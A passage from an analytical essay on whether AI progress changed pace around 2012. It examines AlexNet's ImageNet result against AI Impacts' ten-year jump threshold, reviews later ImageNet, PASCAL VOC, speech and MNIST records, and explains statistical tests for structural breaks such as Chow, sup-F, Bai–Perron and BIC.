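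The 2010 test images avoid this problem, because they are the only ones whose labels the organisers later released. Krizhevsky and colleagues could compare 28.2% for the 2010 winner, 25.7% for the best method published since, and 17.0% for their own network, all on the same test. The jump is then slightly smaller, at 2.5 to 4.8 years. But the 17.0% is for one network, and the contest entry averaged five. If averaging had helped as much on the 2010 images as on the 2012 ones, the error would have been about 15.3% (by coincidence the same as the famous figure) and the jump between 3.2 and 6.6 years. The changes in the test therefore don't affect the conclusion much, and the thin baseline is by far the bigger problem.

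### A threshold almost out of reach

To be ten years ahead of trend in 2012, an entry needed eleven years' worth of progress in one year. On the raw scale that is 11 × 2.4 = 26.4 points, but the 2011 winner's error rate was only 25.8%. Even a program that made no mistakes would have been 9.75 years ahead, so no entry could have reached the ten-year threshold on this scale.

A large enough jump was possible on the other two scales. It would have taken an error of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal one. The 2013 winner had an error of 11.7%, in a year when nearly every entrant had adopted AlexNet's approach. To qualify on the logarithmic scale, then, AlexNet would have had to beat even the next year's winner.

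There is a case for counting in calendar years. They put ships, jets and image recognition on one scale, and they matter to anyone who has to prepare, because a result that comes four years early means four years less warning, whatever the technology. AI Impacts was also looking mainly for very large jumps, and a low threshold would have filled its list with noise.

But a fixed number of years is a much stricter standard in a fast field than in a slow one. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a 12% improvement within one year is a ten-year jump. Between 2012 and 2015, the winning error on ImageNet fell by about 40% a year. At that pace, a ten-year jump in 2013 would have meant an error of 0.06%, or one mistake in about 1,600 images. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found that 5 of the official labels were wrong. At that rate, a program that named every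 object correctly would still have been marked wrong on about 0.3% of the images. The contest also lasted only eight years, so its record was too short to contain ten years of earlier progress.

A fairer threshold might compare each new step with the steps before it. AlexNet's gain was 3.9 times the previous year's on the raw scale, 5.1 times on the logarithmic scale and 6.7 times on the reciprocal scale. But this is the same calculation without the subtraction, and one earlier step is too few to tell how unusual a ratio of five is. A contest with ten or twenty earlier rounds would show how much the steps normally vary.

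Another measure, which doesn't depend on the scale, is how long AlexNet's lead lasted. Rivals overtook it about a year later, at the next contest, where nine of the 18 teams in the main task did better than 16.4%. The University of Oxford's group went from 27.0% to 15.2% on the same test images, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. But the teams knew AlexNet's method by then, so the length of its lead measures how easy it was to copy. The years-ahead figure is a rough estimate of how long the field would have taken to get there without AlexNet. On the logarithmic scale, the old trend would have reached 16.4% in 2016.

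### After 2012

AI Impacts' study stops at AlexNet, but the contest went on until 2017. The start-up Clarifai won in 2013. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the later winners as Google's GoogLeNet in 2014, ResNet in 2015 and SENet in 2017, all deep convolutional networks. The last row of the table gives yearly averages for the two years from 2015 to 2017.

| Year | Winning error (%) | Fall in points | Fall in natural log | Gain in images per mistake |
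|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 13.1 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 0.7 a year | 0.23 a year | 8.2 a year |

In the logarithmic column, AlexNet's improvement is close to the average for the next three years. AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% in 2012, compared with 9% the year before. The winning error then fell by 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015.

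If 2012 had brought only a jump, with progress then returning to its old pace, the winning error in 2015 would have been about 12.6%, but it was 3.57%. If the pace had instead changed after the 2011 contest, with no jump, the winning error in 2012 would have been 15.5% at the average pace of 2012 to 2015, or 17.3% at the average pace of 2012 to 2017. AlexNet's error of 16.4% lies between the two, so on this scale a change in pace accounts for the whole 2012 result without a jump.

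The ImageNet example also shows how the ten-year rule can miss a large change. Measured against the line through 2010 and 2011, the four steps from 2012 to 2015 were 4.1, 2.8, 5.3 and 6.1 years ahead. None reaches ten, yet by 2015 the winner was 18 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts' rules would make the later steps look smaller still, because they average past progress from the first point to the last, and for every step after 2012 that average includes the 2012 result. Calculated that way, the 2013 winner was only about three months ahead.

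The other two columns show different patterns. In images per mistake, every later step was bigger than AlexNet's, so the series looks like an acceleration that began in 2012 and lasted until 2015. In raw percentage points, the 2012 step was about twice the size of any other, and the gains then shrank. A plot of the seven raw error rates shows a jump followed by a moderately faster pace, while a plot of their logarithms shows a bend. On all three scales, progress was faster between 2012 and 2015 than between 2010 and 2011. The researcher Sarah Constantin, who surveyed AI performance in 2017, saw a break in ImageNet at 2012, which is compatible with AI Impacts' finding of no ten-year jump.

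The logarithm seems the best of the three scales, mainly because progress on the raw scale must flatten as errors approach zero. An error rate of 6.7% cannot fall by another 9.4 points. Even the logarithmic pace dropped by more than half after 2015, probably because of saturation. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that the more accurate of the people who tried the task had an error rate of 5.1%, and ResNet was already below that. Once a program outperforms a careful person, a growing share of its remaining errors will be on pictures with a wrong or debatable label. The years after 2015 are therefore a poor guide to the pace of the underlying technology, but leaving them out changes the result little. The 2012 step equals 0.9 years of progress at the pace of 2012 to 2015, and 1.1 years at the pace of 2012 to 2017.

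The small sample is a harder problem to solve. Showing that the pace changed requires an earlier pace to compare with, and here that pace comes from a single interval between two contests. If NEC had not entered in 2010, the fall in log error before AlexNet would have been 0.26 instead of 0.09, and the later pace would have been about twice the earlier one instead of nearly six times. Formal tests for a break need far more data points. The older methods made no headway in 2012, which is some evidence that the earlier pace was slow. Without AlexNet, the winning error would have been 26.2%, slightly above the previous year's, though the harder images may account for that.

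The organisers' second task, in which programs had to name an object and draw a box around it, provides a partial check. The winning error was 42.5% in 2011, when only two teams entered, 34.2% in 2012 with AlexNet, 30.0% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. Those are relative falls of 20%, 12% and 16%. AlexNet's step is the largest, but it is again similar in size to the ones that followed. Because there is only one result before 2012, there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with, and AI Impacts would have excluded the series.

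### A longer baseline: PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC, the older and smaller contest that ImageNet grew out of, is the obvious place to look for more history. It ran from 2005 to 2012, so it should give seven years of progress before AlexNet.

In practice it gives fewer. Until 2008 the organisers released an entirely new set of images every year, so a higher score could mean a better program or an easier test. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in the organisers' retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, that from 2009 they kept the old images and added new ones. All the programs from 2009 to 2012 can therefore be compared on the same test, which gives four rounds. That is better than two, but still a short series.

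In the contest's detection task, programs had to find every object of 20 kinds, such as buses and sheep, and draw a box around each. A program also gave a confidence level for every box. Its average precision for one kind of object was high if it found most of those objects and its confident boxes were mostly right. A box counted as right if it overlapped enough with the one a human annotator drew. The mean average precision is the average of these scores over the 20 kinds, and a perfect score is 100%.

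Everingham and colleagues describe gradual improvement. In classification, where a program identifies which kinds of object a picture contains, the best score rose between 2009 and 2012 for all 20 kinds, though not every year. Detection also improved for most kinds, but the trend was weaker. In segmentation, where a program labels each pixel, the best score rose steadily every year. The winning methods of 2012 that they describe refined the older approach, which used hand-designed features and support vector machines. The contest most closely related to ImageNet's therefore ended without a comparable jump, in the same autumn that AlexNet won.

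This is less odd than it sounds, because PASCAL VOC had only 11,540 images for training and validation, about a hundredth as many as ImageNet. It was already hard to keep a network of AlexNet's size from memorising ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

The break came when researchers found a way to reuse what a network had learned on ImageNet. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called R-CNN. An existing algorithm first proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. The program stretches each region to a standard size and passes it through a convolutional network. A set of simple classifiers then uses the network's output to decide whether the region shows a bus, a sheep or none of the target objects. The team trained the network on ImageNet, which had plenty of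 labels, and then fine-tuned it on the much smaller set of labels in PASCAL VOC.

R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 version of the detection task, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, which was therefore about 41% or a little less. On the 2010 version, Girshick and colleagues compared R-CNN with an older system that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features. The older system scored 35.1% and R-CNN scored 53.7%, so the gain cannot have come from better proposed regions.

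Whether R-CNN was a ten-year jump depends on how fast detection scores had been rising, because even a modest improvement is worth many years when the trend is flat. R-CNN gained at least 12 points and arrived within about two years of the last contest. If the best score had been rising by two points a year, R-CNN was some four or five years ahead of trend. If it had been rising by one point a year or less, R-CNN was at least ten years ahead and would pass AI Impacts' threshold. The people who knew the record best disagreed about the trend. Everingham and colleagues saw a gradual increase, while Girshick and colleagues wrote that performance had "plateaued in the last few years". Girshick and colleagues were presenting a new method, which gave them a reason to describe the old ones as stuck.

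R-CNN also does little to confirm the date. It appeared more than a year after AlexNet and relied on a network trained on ImageNet, so its success was a consequence of the 2012 result, not a separate break. It did show that AlexNet's success extended to finding objects within a picture, which the veterans in Florence had doubted. ImageNet added its own detection task in 2013, and the best score rose from 22.6% that year to 43.9% in 2014. That was the largest yearly gain in detection on ImageNet's record, and it came two years after AlexNet. Part of the gain came from additional training data, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that each addition was worth only about one to four points.

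## Statistical tests for a change in growth rate

The years-ahead calculation does not account for noise. Results scatter around any trend, so a series can seem to jump or bend even when the underlying trend has not changed. Economists have worked on this problem since at least 1960, because they often need to know whether a crisis or a new policy changed the growth of output or prices. Most of their methods also work for data on technology.

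### The Chow test

Let y be the logarithm of a metric, so that exponential growth is a straight line. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, or SSR. A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. A line that may break at date T has the equation

y(t) = a + b·t + D·(u + v·(t − T)) + noise

where D is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient u is the jump and v is the change of growth rate. If both are zero, one line describes the whole period.

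Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gave a systematic account of how to test whether new observations belong to the same line as older ones. An analyst who knows the date of the possible break fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the points before and after. The test statistic is

F = ((SSR₁ − SSR₂) / k) / (SSR₂ / (n − 2k))

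SSR₁ is for the single line, SSR₂ is the total for the two separate lines, and k is the number of coefficients per line (2, for a slope and an intercept). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement per extra coefficient, in the numerator, with the scatter that remains, in the denominator.

Take an invented series of 24 yearly points, with an SSR of 2.4 for one line and 0.8 for two. Then

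F = (1.6 / 2) / (0.8 / 20) = 0.8 / 0.04 = 20

If there were no break, and the errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, F would exceed 3.49 only 5% of the time and would reach 20 in about one series in 59,000. The analyst can therefore reject the single line, but needs separate estimates of u and v to tell whether the series jumped, changed its growth rate or did both.

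Chow's paper also covers the case in which the later points are too few for a line of their own. The analyst then checks how badly the old line predicts them. With n₁ early points and m new ones,

F = ((SSR_all − SSR_early) / m) / (SSR_early / (n₁ − k))

For one new point, this amounts to checking whether it falls outside the old line's prediction interval. AlexNet was one new point on ImageNet, but the formula is undefined there because only two contests came before it. A line passes exactly through any two points, so n₁ − k and SSR_early are both zero, and there is no scatter to compare AlexNet's step with.

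### Searching for the date

The 3.49 threshold applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. But people often look at a chart first and test for a break where it bends. According to Casini and Perron's 2018 review, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 making this search explicit by calculating the statistic for every candidate date and keeping the largest value, known as sup-F.

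The largest of many values tends to be high even when there is no break, so sup-F needs a higher threshold. The usual theory for finding that threshold fails because, without a break, there is no true break date for the estimate to approach. Andrews (1993) derived the correct distribution in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* and tabulated its thresholds by simulation.

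Analysts must also exclude candidate break dates near the ends of the series, where one unusual point can change the slope of a line fitted to only a few points. The usual rule excludes the first and last 15% of dates. The thresholds below come from Andrews's corrected 2003 table, divided by two to put them on the scale of F.

| Dates searched | 5% threshold for F |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.0 |
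| Middle 20% of the series | 4.6 |
| Middle 50% | 5.4 |
| Middle 70% (the usual rule) | 5.9 |
| Middle 90% | 6.4 |

These values assume a large sample, which is why the first is 3.0 and not 3.49. The invented series passes easily with an F of 20, but a weaker result might not. For 24 points and a date fixed in advance, chance alone would produce an F of 5.0 or higher less than 2% of the time. After a search of the middle 70% of the series, that probability, the p-value, is 10%.

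For technology trends, even this threshold is slightly too low. Andrews assumed that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the sample, but in a growth trend the explanatory variable is time, which always increases. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, calculated thresholds for this case. With the usual 15% left out at each end, the threshold for significance at the 5% level rises from 5.9 to 6.4.

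The standard thresholds can also be unreliable for short series. Hansen (2012), in the lecture *Structural Breaks*, tested an equation for US economic growth with seven coefficients, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's theory gave a p-value of 0.8%, apparently strong evidence of a break. Hansen then generated at least a thousand artificial series with no break, found the largest statistic in each, and counted how many of these exceeded the statistic from the real data. The p-value rose to 10.6%. The printed thresholds should not be trusted for 24 yearly points without a similar simulation, since the theoretical p-value was this far off with two hundred quarters of data.

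### Several breaks

Progress in a technology may speed up and later slow down again, as the ImageNet results did after 2015. Testing for one break at a time can miss this pattern, because a single break anywhere improves the fit very little when the last period has the same trend as the first.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total SSR. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical, since 100 points allow about 72 million ways to place five breaks. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, avoid most of that work with dynamic programming. There are only 5,050 unbroken stretches within 100 points, so a computer can fit a line to each of them once and then build up the answer:

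S(m, t) = smallest value over s of [S(m − 1, s) + SSR(s + 1, t)]

S(m, t) is the lowest total SSR for the first t points with m breaks. To find it, the computer tries each possible date s for the last break, adds the SSR of the final stretch to the lowest total already found for the points before s with m − 1 breaks, and keeps the smallest sum.

Each added break lowers the SSR, so the analyst still needs a rule for stopping. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If it detects a break, further tests compare one break with two, two with three and so on. Starting instead with a test of no breaks against one is riskier because the sequence often stops too early. Casini and Perron also cite a proof that locating breaks one after another, which works for many other models, can fail when the breaks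 are in a linear trend.

The standard method, the Bai–Perron procedure, also has a limitation that matters for 2012. According to the manual from Estima, which makes statistical software, the procedure can handle a trend whose level and slope both change, or one whose level changes while the slope stays fixed, but not one whose slope changes without a jump. An analyst who uses it to look for a change in growth rate alone will get a broken line with some jump in it, even if the true jump is zero.

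### Comparing curves with BIC

So far the choice has been between one straight line and several. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, can compare curves of quite different shapes, including kinked lines and hyperbolas. With normally distributed errors it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n · ln(SSR / n) + q · ln(n)

where q is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The first term rewards a close fit. The second adds a penalty for every parameter, which for 24 points is ln 24, or about 3.2. For the invented series the calculation goes as follows.

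| Curve | SSR | Parameters | Fit term | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2.4 | 2 | −55.3 | 6.4 | −48.9 |
| Two lines, date fixed in advance | 0.8 | 4 | −81.6 | 12.7 | −68.9 |
| Two lines, date found by search | 0.8 | 5 | −81.6 | 15.9 | −65.7 |

Even with the date counted as a fifth parameter, two lines have the better BIC by about 17 points. But BIC requires less evidence for a break than a proper significance test does. With 24 data points, two lines and a searched date would have the better BIC whenever F exceeded 4.9, while Kurozumi's threshold for significance is 6.4. Casini and Perron report simulations in which sequential tests found the right number of breaks more reliably than information criteria did.

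The main advantage of BIC is that it can compare a kinked line with a smooth curve. A kinked line has four parameters: an intercept, two slopes and a date. A hyperbola has only two, the same as a straight line. If the hyperbola fits a series of this length as well as the kinked line does, its BIC is better by 6.4 points.

### How precisely the data fix the date

A test may show convincingly that a trend changed but leave the date of the change uncertain. Analysts usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. From the 24 points, the analyst draws 24 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the curves to this new sample and searches again for the best date, because keeping the date fixed would hide the uncertainty being measured. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the dates gives a 90% interval.

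*Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) argues, however, that the standard versions of the bootstrap fail to give valid confidence intervals for the date of a jump. Roughly, they fail because the estimated date depends on the few points on either side of the jump, and ordinary resampling can only repeat or omit those points. The paper studies a smoothed version that instead draws new points from an estimated distribution.

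Formula-based intervals have problems too. The standard one, due to Bai, is too narrow when the break is small. A rival method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller is more reliable, but its intervals can be very wide. Hansen applied both to the fall in the volatility of US growth, where the data pointed to a strong single break in 1983. Bai's 90% interval covers three quarters of 1983, while Elliott and Müller's runs from late 1980 to late 1993. An interval of that width centred on 2012 would stretch from about 2006 to 2018, too wide to show whether AlexNet had anything to do with the break.

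### Scoring curves on data they have not seen

BIC corrects for flexibility with a formula. Expanding-window cross-validation does it by prediction. The analyst fits every candidate curve to the earliest part of the series and records how far each misses the later points. The next point then joins the fitting set, and the analyst refits and scores all the curves again, continuing until the data run out. The usual score is the root mean square error,

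RMSE = √(average of (actual − predicted)²)

over a fixed distance into the future. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, chose six months as its main distance before comparing the curves.

The earlier comparison of a hyperbola and an exponential, both fitted to the first four values of the series 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, amounts to the first round of such a test. The second round adds the fifth value to the fitting set. An exponential through the first and fifth points then predicts 39 for the sixth, still far below 60, while the hyperbola again predicts it correctly. With noisy data the difference in accuracy would be smaller, but a curve that fits past values only because it is flexible usually predicts new ones less accurately than its rival.

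Cross-validation penalises models of real sudden breaks, because no curve can predict a break from data that end before it. A kinked line can score well only when the data used to fit it already include several points after the kink. Cross-validation also leaves fewer points for fitting, because some must be held back for testing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to the capabilities of AI models and, because there are so few models, measures the error on the same points used for fitting. This favours curves with more parameters.

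### What goes wrong with technology data

People test 2012 because AlexNet's ImageNet result stood out that year, so a test on an ImageNet series cannot fairly use the lower threshold for a date fixed in advance. That threshold is defensible for a series from another field, such as speech recognition, because the year was not chosen from that series. Training compute is an intermediate case because AlexNet is one of the data points. A sensible compromise is to search a few years around 2012, which gives a threshold between the one for a fixed date and the one for a search over the whole series.

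Many technology series cause a different problem because they include only the best result so far, and one lucky or unusually expensive system can hold a record for years. If a yearly chart carries that record forward, one surprise affects several consecutive points, so the errors are correlated and the points provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Suppose neighbouring errors in the invented series had a correlation of 0.5, fading geometrically with distance. The variance relevant to the trend would be about (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times the ordinary one, and F would fall from 20 to roughly 6.7, barely above Kurozumi's threshold. At a correlation of 0.7, F would be about 3.5, and the break would no longer be significant. A busier field also sets records more often simply because it makes more attempts.

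In the extreme case, shocks never fade. If every team builds on the best existing system, a lucky advance raises all later results, and the series is a random walk with an upward drift. Such a series strays from any straight line, with long stretches that look like separate trends. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change of slope that are valid whether shocks fade or persist. A simpler check is to compare the average yearly gain before and after the date, because the gains in a pure random walk are independent even though the levels are not.

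The amount of noise may also change, since estimates for old systems are often rougher than those for recent ones. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when variance is uneven or when explanatory variables change slowly. They propose a "wild" bootstrap to build artificial series. It multiplies each residual by a random number with an average of zero and leaves it at its original date, so noisy periods stay noisy.

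Short early records are particularly damaging because the precision of a slope increases quickly with the length of a series. For n evenly spaced points, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

where σ is the typical size of the noise. With four yearly points this is 0.45σ, and with twelve it is 0.08σ. Tripling the record makes the slope more than five times as precise. Requiring a minimum number of points on each side of a break helps, and Epoch AI sets it at ten in its fits to training compute.

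The way people assembled the data can also create a break. Suppose AI systems of every size appear each year, and sizes across the whole range grow at the same steady rate. If a database includes typical systems before 2012 but only the largest ones afterwards, it will show a jump caused entirely by the selection. If the selection shifts gradually towards larger systems, the growth rate will seem to rise. None of the tests above can distinguish these effects from a real change in AI progress, because they use only the recorded data.

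Smooth acceleration may be the most misleading case. The same hyperbola, 600/(60 − t), sampled every two years from year 0 to year 46, gives 24 points with no noise. The best-fitting pair of straight lines on a logarithmic scale breaks around year 30, with a doubling time of 31 years before the break and 15 years after. Sup-F is about 138, nearly seven times the value for the invented series with 24 noisy points. A high F shows only that a single straight line fits badly, so it is evidence of a break only if smooth curves fit badly too.

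Finally, tests are weak just after a break. If a growth rate changes by v a year, the series is v away from its old line after one year, 2v after two, and so on. The evidence depends on the sum of the squares of these gaps, which is 5v² after two years, 30v² after four and 204v² after eight. So a change that was invisible in 2014 could be obvious by 2020, and a negative result soon after the event is weak evidence that nothing changed. The 15% rule makes this worse by excluding the most recent dates. Hansen notes that the Chow test can still examine the end of a series but relies on normally distributed errors, and he recommends a later test by Andrews that does not.

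### What a fair test of 2012 would fix in advance

An analyst can make each of the choices described so far in several ways, and trying more than one makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent metrics contain no breaks, there is still a 64% chance that at least one appears to show a break at the 5% significance level. For a test to be fair, the analyst therefore has to settle the main choices before anyone looks at the outcome.

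Whether a test finds a change in growth rate can depend on the metric alone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models plan research experiments. One metric, how much less computing time a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The other metric, the model's final score relative to the expert's in the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. An analyst testing for a change in 2012 should therefore name the series, state a rule for including systems that applies equally to early and late years, and justify the scale. A logarithmic scale suits training compute, but the analyst should check error rates on each defensible scale.

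The period needs a fixed start and end, with at least ten data points on each side of 2012 if the series has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes ways to measure whether AI progress is speeding up, requires a fixed time frame for the baseline trend. If the baseline is continually updated with new data, steady acceleration raises its slope too, and a break may never appear, however large the total speed-up.

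The test should compare a straight line, a line that jumps but keeps its slope, a line that changes slope without jumping, a line that does both, and at least one smoothly accelerating curve. Without an accelerating curve, the test would almost certainly find a break in any accelerating series.

A reasonable rule for identifying a break around 2012 might have three conditions. Sup-F for dates from 2010 to 2014 should exceed a 5% threshold taken from simulated series with the same length, noise and correlation as the real one. The interval for the break date should contain 2012 and be only a few years wide. The broken curve should also predict later points better than the smooth one. The estimates of u and v would then show separately whether there was a jump and whether the growth rate changed.

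The rule should also specify when a negative result counts. Adding a break of known size to artificial data shows how often the test detects it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data in this way to check how soon its method would detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and how often it would raise a false alarm. If a test of 2012 would miss most doublings of the growth rate, a negative result is not good evidence that the rate stayed the same.

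Anyone designing these tests now already knows what happened at ImageNet, so the tests cannot be blind. An analyst can still write down the rule, apply it to fields whose results did not help make 2012 famous, and publish the answer for each reasonable set of choices, not only the most striking answer.

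## Other fields, and when the change began

ImageNet's record before AlexNet is too short to settle much, but other tasks have their own records. If a new era in AI began in 2012, results in speech, handwriting and language should also have departed from their earlier trends at about the same time.

In an early survey, published in 2017, Sarah Constantin charted the best results over time in games, images, speech, translation and written text, and looked for places where deep learning had changed the trend. Image and speech recognition showed such breaks, while strategy games and most language tasks did not. Translation was unclear because scoring methods disagreed, and arcade games had no earlier results for comparison. Constantin suggested that deep networks might be best suited to sensory data. The survey judged trends by eye, often from only a handful of points per chart, so the numbers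 need closer examination.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, misses or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In the early 2010s most programs still combined two older techniques. A hidden Markov model modelled how one sound follows another, and Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a sum of bell curves, scored how well each short slice of audio fitted each sound. Deep learning replaced the Gaussian mixtures, and the rest of the program stayed the same.

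In November 2012 four groups, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, jointly reported the results of this replacement. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng et al., 2012) compared old and new programs on five large tasks.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Old method, error (%) | Deep network, error (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
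| Telephone conversations | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The two programs in each row were trained on the same speech, except that Google's older system was trained on far more than 5,870 hours. The deep networks outperformed the older systems in every row, but by very different margins.

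The 32% improvement in the first row also makes the advance look larger than it was. The telephone conversations come from Switchboard, a standard test collection of recorded calls between strangers. An older type of system, trained on 2,000 hours of speech and making several passes over each recording, already had an error rate of 17.1%. The deep network's error rate was only 6% lower than that, and on a second set of calls the two systems were nearly the same, at 18.6% and 18.5%. The new method needed much less data and a much simpler program, but it barely improved on the best available result.

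Switchboard has one of the longer histories of results in AI. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviewed twenty years of those results and reported a new record. The table adds the deep network's 16.1%, from about 2011, and the 2016 record of 6.6%, from *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Kuo, 2016).

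| Year | Word error rate (%) | Average yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43 | |
| 2000 | 19.3 | 15% |
| 2004 | 15.2 | 6% |
| 2011 | 16.1 | none |
| 2015 | 8.0 | 16% |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 18% |

Speech recognition error rates show no jump in 2011. Progress was then much faster than it had been for a decade, but about as fast as in the late 1990s. On a logarithmic scale, extending a line through the 1995 and 2004 results gives an error rate of 4.3% in 2015, about half the actual figure. Even a line through the 2000 and 2004 results gives 7.9%, almost exactly what IBM achieved. By that standard, deep learning returned speech recognition to its old trend after a long stall.

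The weak point in this argument is the 2004 figure, which comes from different recordings. On the calls from the 2000 evaluation, the best older system that Hinton and colleagues list had cut the error rate only from 19.3% to 17.1%, or by about 1% a year. Deep networks then cut it from 16.1% to 6.6% on the same calls in five years. This comparison should count for more because the test stays the same, and it makes speech a fairly clear case of a change in growth rate without a jump.

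Part of the faster pace came from more data. IBM's 2015 system learned from 1,975 hours of speech, but IBM had already reached 10.4% with about 300 hours, so the networks were also getting better at using the same amount of data. Hinton and colleagues correctly predicted in 2012 that the gap between the two methods would keep growing for some time.

The later Switchboard results are harder to use. Saon and colleagues put human error at around 4%, and within two years another group claimed to have matched people. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) disputes this, partly because many speakers in the test calls also appear in the training calls, which makes programs look better than they are. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, lowered the record error rate to 2.3%, but they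 first corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules, so their figure is not comparable with the earlier ones.

### Handwriting, traffic signs and small photographs

The best-known test of handwriting recognition is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits. The lowest error rate fell quickly at first, from about 0.7% in 1998 to 0.40% in 2003, and then barely changed. The best result of 2006 was 0.39%, or one fewer misread digit among the 10,000 test images.

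A Swiss group that included Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber ended the stall. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reported an error of 0.35% with a plain network of the kind researchers had used in the 1980s, but with 12 million weights and running on a graphics card. To keep the network from memorising the digits, the group slightly stretched and rotated every training image before each round, so the same image rarely appeared twice. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.31% with a committee of such networks. In February 2012, eight months before AlexNet, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 0.23% with a committee of 35 convolutional networks.

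The error fell by about 11% a year from 1998 to 2003, by 2% a year from 2003 to 2010 and by 19% a year from 2010 to 2012. Speech followed the same pattern, with a stall in the 2000s and then a return to a fast pace. As with ImageNet, the size of any jump depends on the baseline. The 2012 result was about one year ahead of trend compared with the average pace from 1998 to 2006. It was 57 years ahead compared with the pace from 2003 to 2006, but the improvement over those three years was only one fewer misread digit. On a fresh set of 10,000 images, chance alone would change a count of 40 errors by about six.

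The fast period could not last either, because the committee's error rate was already close to the human rate of about 0.2%. Several of the 23 images it got wrong have broken strokes or incorrect labels. MNIST results can show that progress sped up around 2010, but not whether the faster pace would have continued.

Cireşan and colleagues also tried their 2012 networks on other sets of images. The gains over the best earlier results were large:

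| Task | Best earlier error (%) | Deep networks (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten capital letters | 6.44 | 1.83 | 72% |
| Small colour photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 18.50 | 11.21 | 39% |
| Scanned Chinese characters | 10.01 | 6.5 | 35% |
| Chinese characters from recorded pen strokes | 7.61 | 5.61 | 26% |

AlexNet cut the record error on ImageNet by 36%, which would put it near the middle of this table. Cuts of similar proportion had therefore already happened several times on easier images before October 2012. None of the results in the table has a long enough history behind it to show how many years ahead of trend it was, and a group that tests its method on many data sets naturally reports the ones where it did well.

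Traffic-sign recognition has no earlier trend to compare against, because its main contest began in 2011. The Swiss group won it, and in the 2012 paper its networks had an error rate of 0.54%. People made about twice as many mistakes on the same task. The runner-up, at 1.69%, was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's laboratory, and the best entry that used another method had an error rate of 3.86%. Convolutional networks therefore took the first two places in a public image contest a year before AlexNet.

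### Language, translation and chess

Deep learning came later to written language, and the evidence of a break around 2012 is weak. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another, and speech recognisers use one to choose between phrases that sound alike. In 2010, a neural language model from Tomáš Mikolov's group beat every competitor on a task based on The Wall Street Journal. Five years later, such models were still only an addition to older ones. In IBM's 2015 speech system, an older model based on counts of word sequences gave an error rate of 8.8%. Adding another non-neural model lowered this to 8.4%, and adding neural language models lowered it to 8.0%. By contrast, using a neural network for the part of a recogniser that handles sound had cut errors by up to a third.

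Other language tasks in Constantin's survey show a similar pattern. Programs that pick out the sentence answering a question had improved fairly steadily for years. Neural networks were first used for this task in 2014, and they were not much better than the best program of 2013. The best program for recognising paraphrases used no deep learning.

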